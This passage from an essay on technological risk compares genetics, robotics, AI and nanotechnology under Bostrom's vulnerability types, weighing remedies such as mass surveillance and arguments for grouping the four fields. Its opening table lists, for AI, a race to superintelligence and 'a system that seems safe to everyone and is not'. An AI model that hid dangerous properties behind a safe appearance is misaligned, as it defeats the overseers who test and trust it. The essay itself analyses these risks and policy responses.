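|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | A pathogen that a small team could make | A biological arms race | No clear case | Mirror bacteria, if nobody had seen the danger |
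| Robotics | Drones, if millions became cheap and easy to hide | Drones that make a first strike safer | Machines that gradually replace human workers and soldiers | No clear case |
| Artificial intelligence | Expert help for would-be attackers | A race to superintelligence | Companies that each hand over a few more decisions | A system that seems safe to everyone and is not |
| Nanotechnology | Nanofactories on open sale | An arms race | No clear case | An unforeseen replicator |
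| Main remedy | Policing that stops attacks in advance | Agreements between powerful states | Global rules that bind everyone | Caution and research before use |

AI appears in every column, so "AI risk" covers at least four problems with different solutions. For example, requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers would do nothing about two governments racing to superintelligence, and a treaty between those governments might do little about a lone attacker.

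The same remedy can also reduce some risks much more than others. Bostrom thinks a campaign that halved the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of powers of ten, halving the number available removes only 0.30 of one step (the base-10 logarithm of 2). With a million such people, there are six steps from one to a million, so the risk falls by 0.30/6, or 5 percent. With 1,000 people, there are three steps, so it falls by 10 percent. In a Type 2a case, by contrast, better relations between two superpowers could remove most of the danger.

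Bostrom considers a remedy that would cover Type 1 whatever the technology. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor for suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism and does not conclude that such a system would be desirable overall. Cremer and Kemp cite it as a proposal some people would find appalling. A single remedy for many technologies might look like this, and it is far more drastic than Bostrom's suggestions for biology alone, such as background checks in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

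In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warned that extreme cases are bad guides to policy. The lack of a trend is some evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could arrive without one.

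The four types also don't account for probability or timing, so an assembler that may never exist appears alongside an AI system that companies are already building. Nor can an inspector work out which building to visit from knowing only that a danger is of Type 1.

### The case for keeping the four together

Supporters of a broad grouping can accept most of this. Their best argument is that specialists in one field can miss risks that arise from combining several. An AI company may not know which biological questions are dangerous, a DNA supplier may not know what the newest design programs can do, and each may assume that the other is handling the problem. Wilson's proposal for a single treaty rested partly on this worry.

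The Microsoft project on DNA screening shows that such a gap existed between AI and biology, but the project needed only those two fields. A nanotechnologist would have had little to contribute, and a roboticist would become useful only once automated laboratories did more of the work. This defence supports cooperation wherever two technologies meet in practice, but it does not show that all four need a common institution. Some important gaps also involve technologies outside GRAIN, such as the one between AI and nuclear deterrence.

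Another defence is that safeguards developed for one technology carry over to others. According to Brown and Duguid, the Foresight Institute modelled its nanotechnology guidelines on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering. In 2023 Anthropic based its AI safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. Checking customers makes sense for both DNA suppliers and AI companies.

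Safety practices from biology only partly carry over to AI. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling and can look up the right precautions, whereas an AI developer has to discover what a new model can do, and users may later find abilities that the tests missed. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to them. General practices carry over best, such as setting limits in advance and giving the riskiest access to the fewest people. But AI developers could also learn those from aviation and nuclear power, so these practices are not a special reason to group the four technologies.

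The last defence of the grouping is that a broad list stops people from overlooking a new danger, since a specialist in one field may not look beyond it. Four technologies can combine in 11 ways: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. One of the pairs is AI with biology, and Joy foresaw something like it in 2000, which counts in favour of the broad view.

But the list provided no basis for checking that pair before robotics with nanotechnology, or for identifying mirror bacteria, a danger within a single field that biologists recognised from the details of how immune systems work. The scheme of Avin and colleagues is broader. Its seven groups of critical systems, three kinds of spread and four levels of failure make 84 combinations to consider, although many would be empty.

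A list is still an easy way to remind people to look at each risk, as long as they revise it. Bostrom's 2002 list put the misuse of nanotechnology first, and anyone who had divided their efforts by that ranking would have spent the next two decades preparing mainly for a machine that nobody has built.
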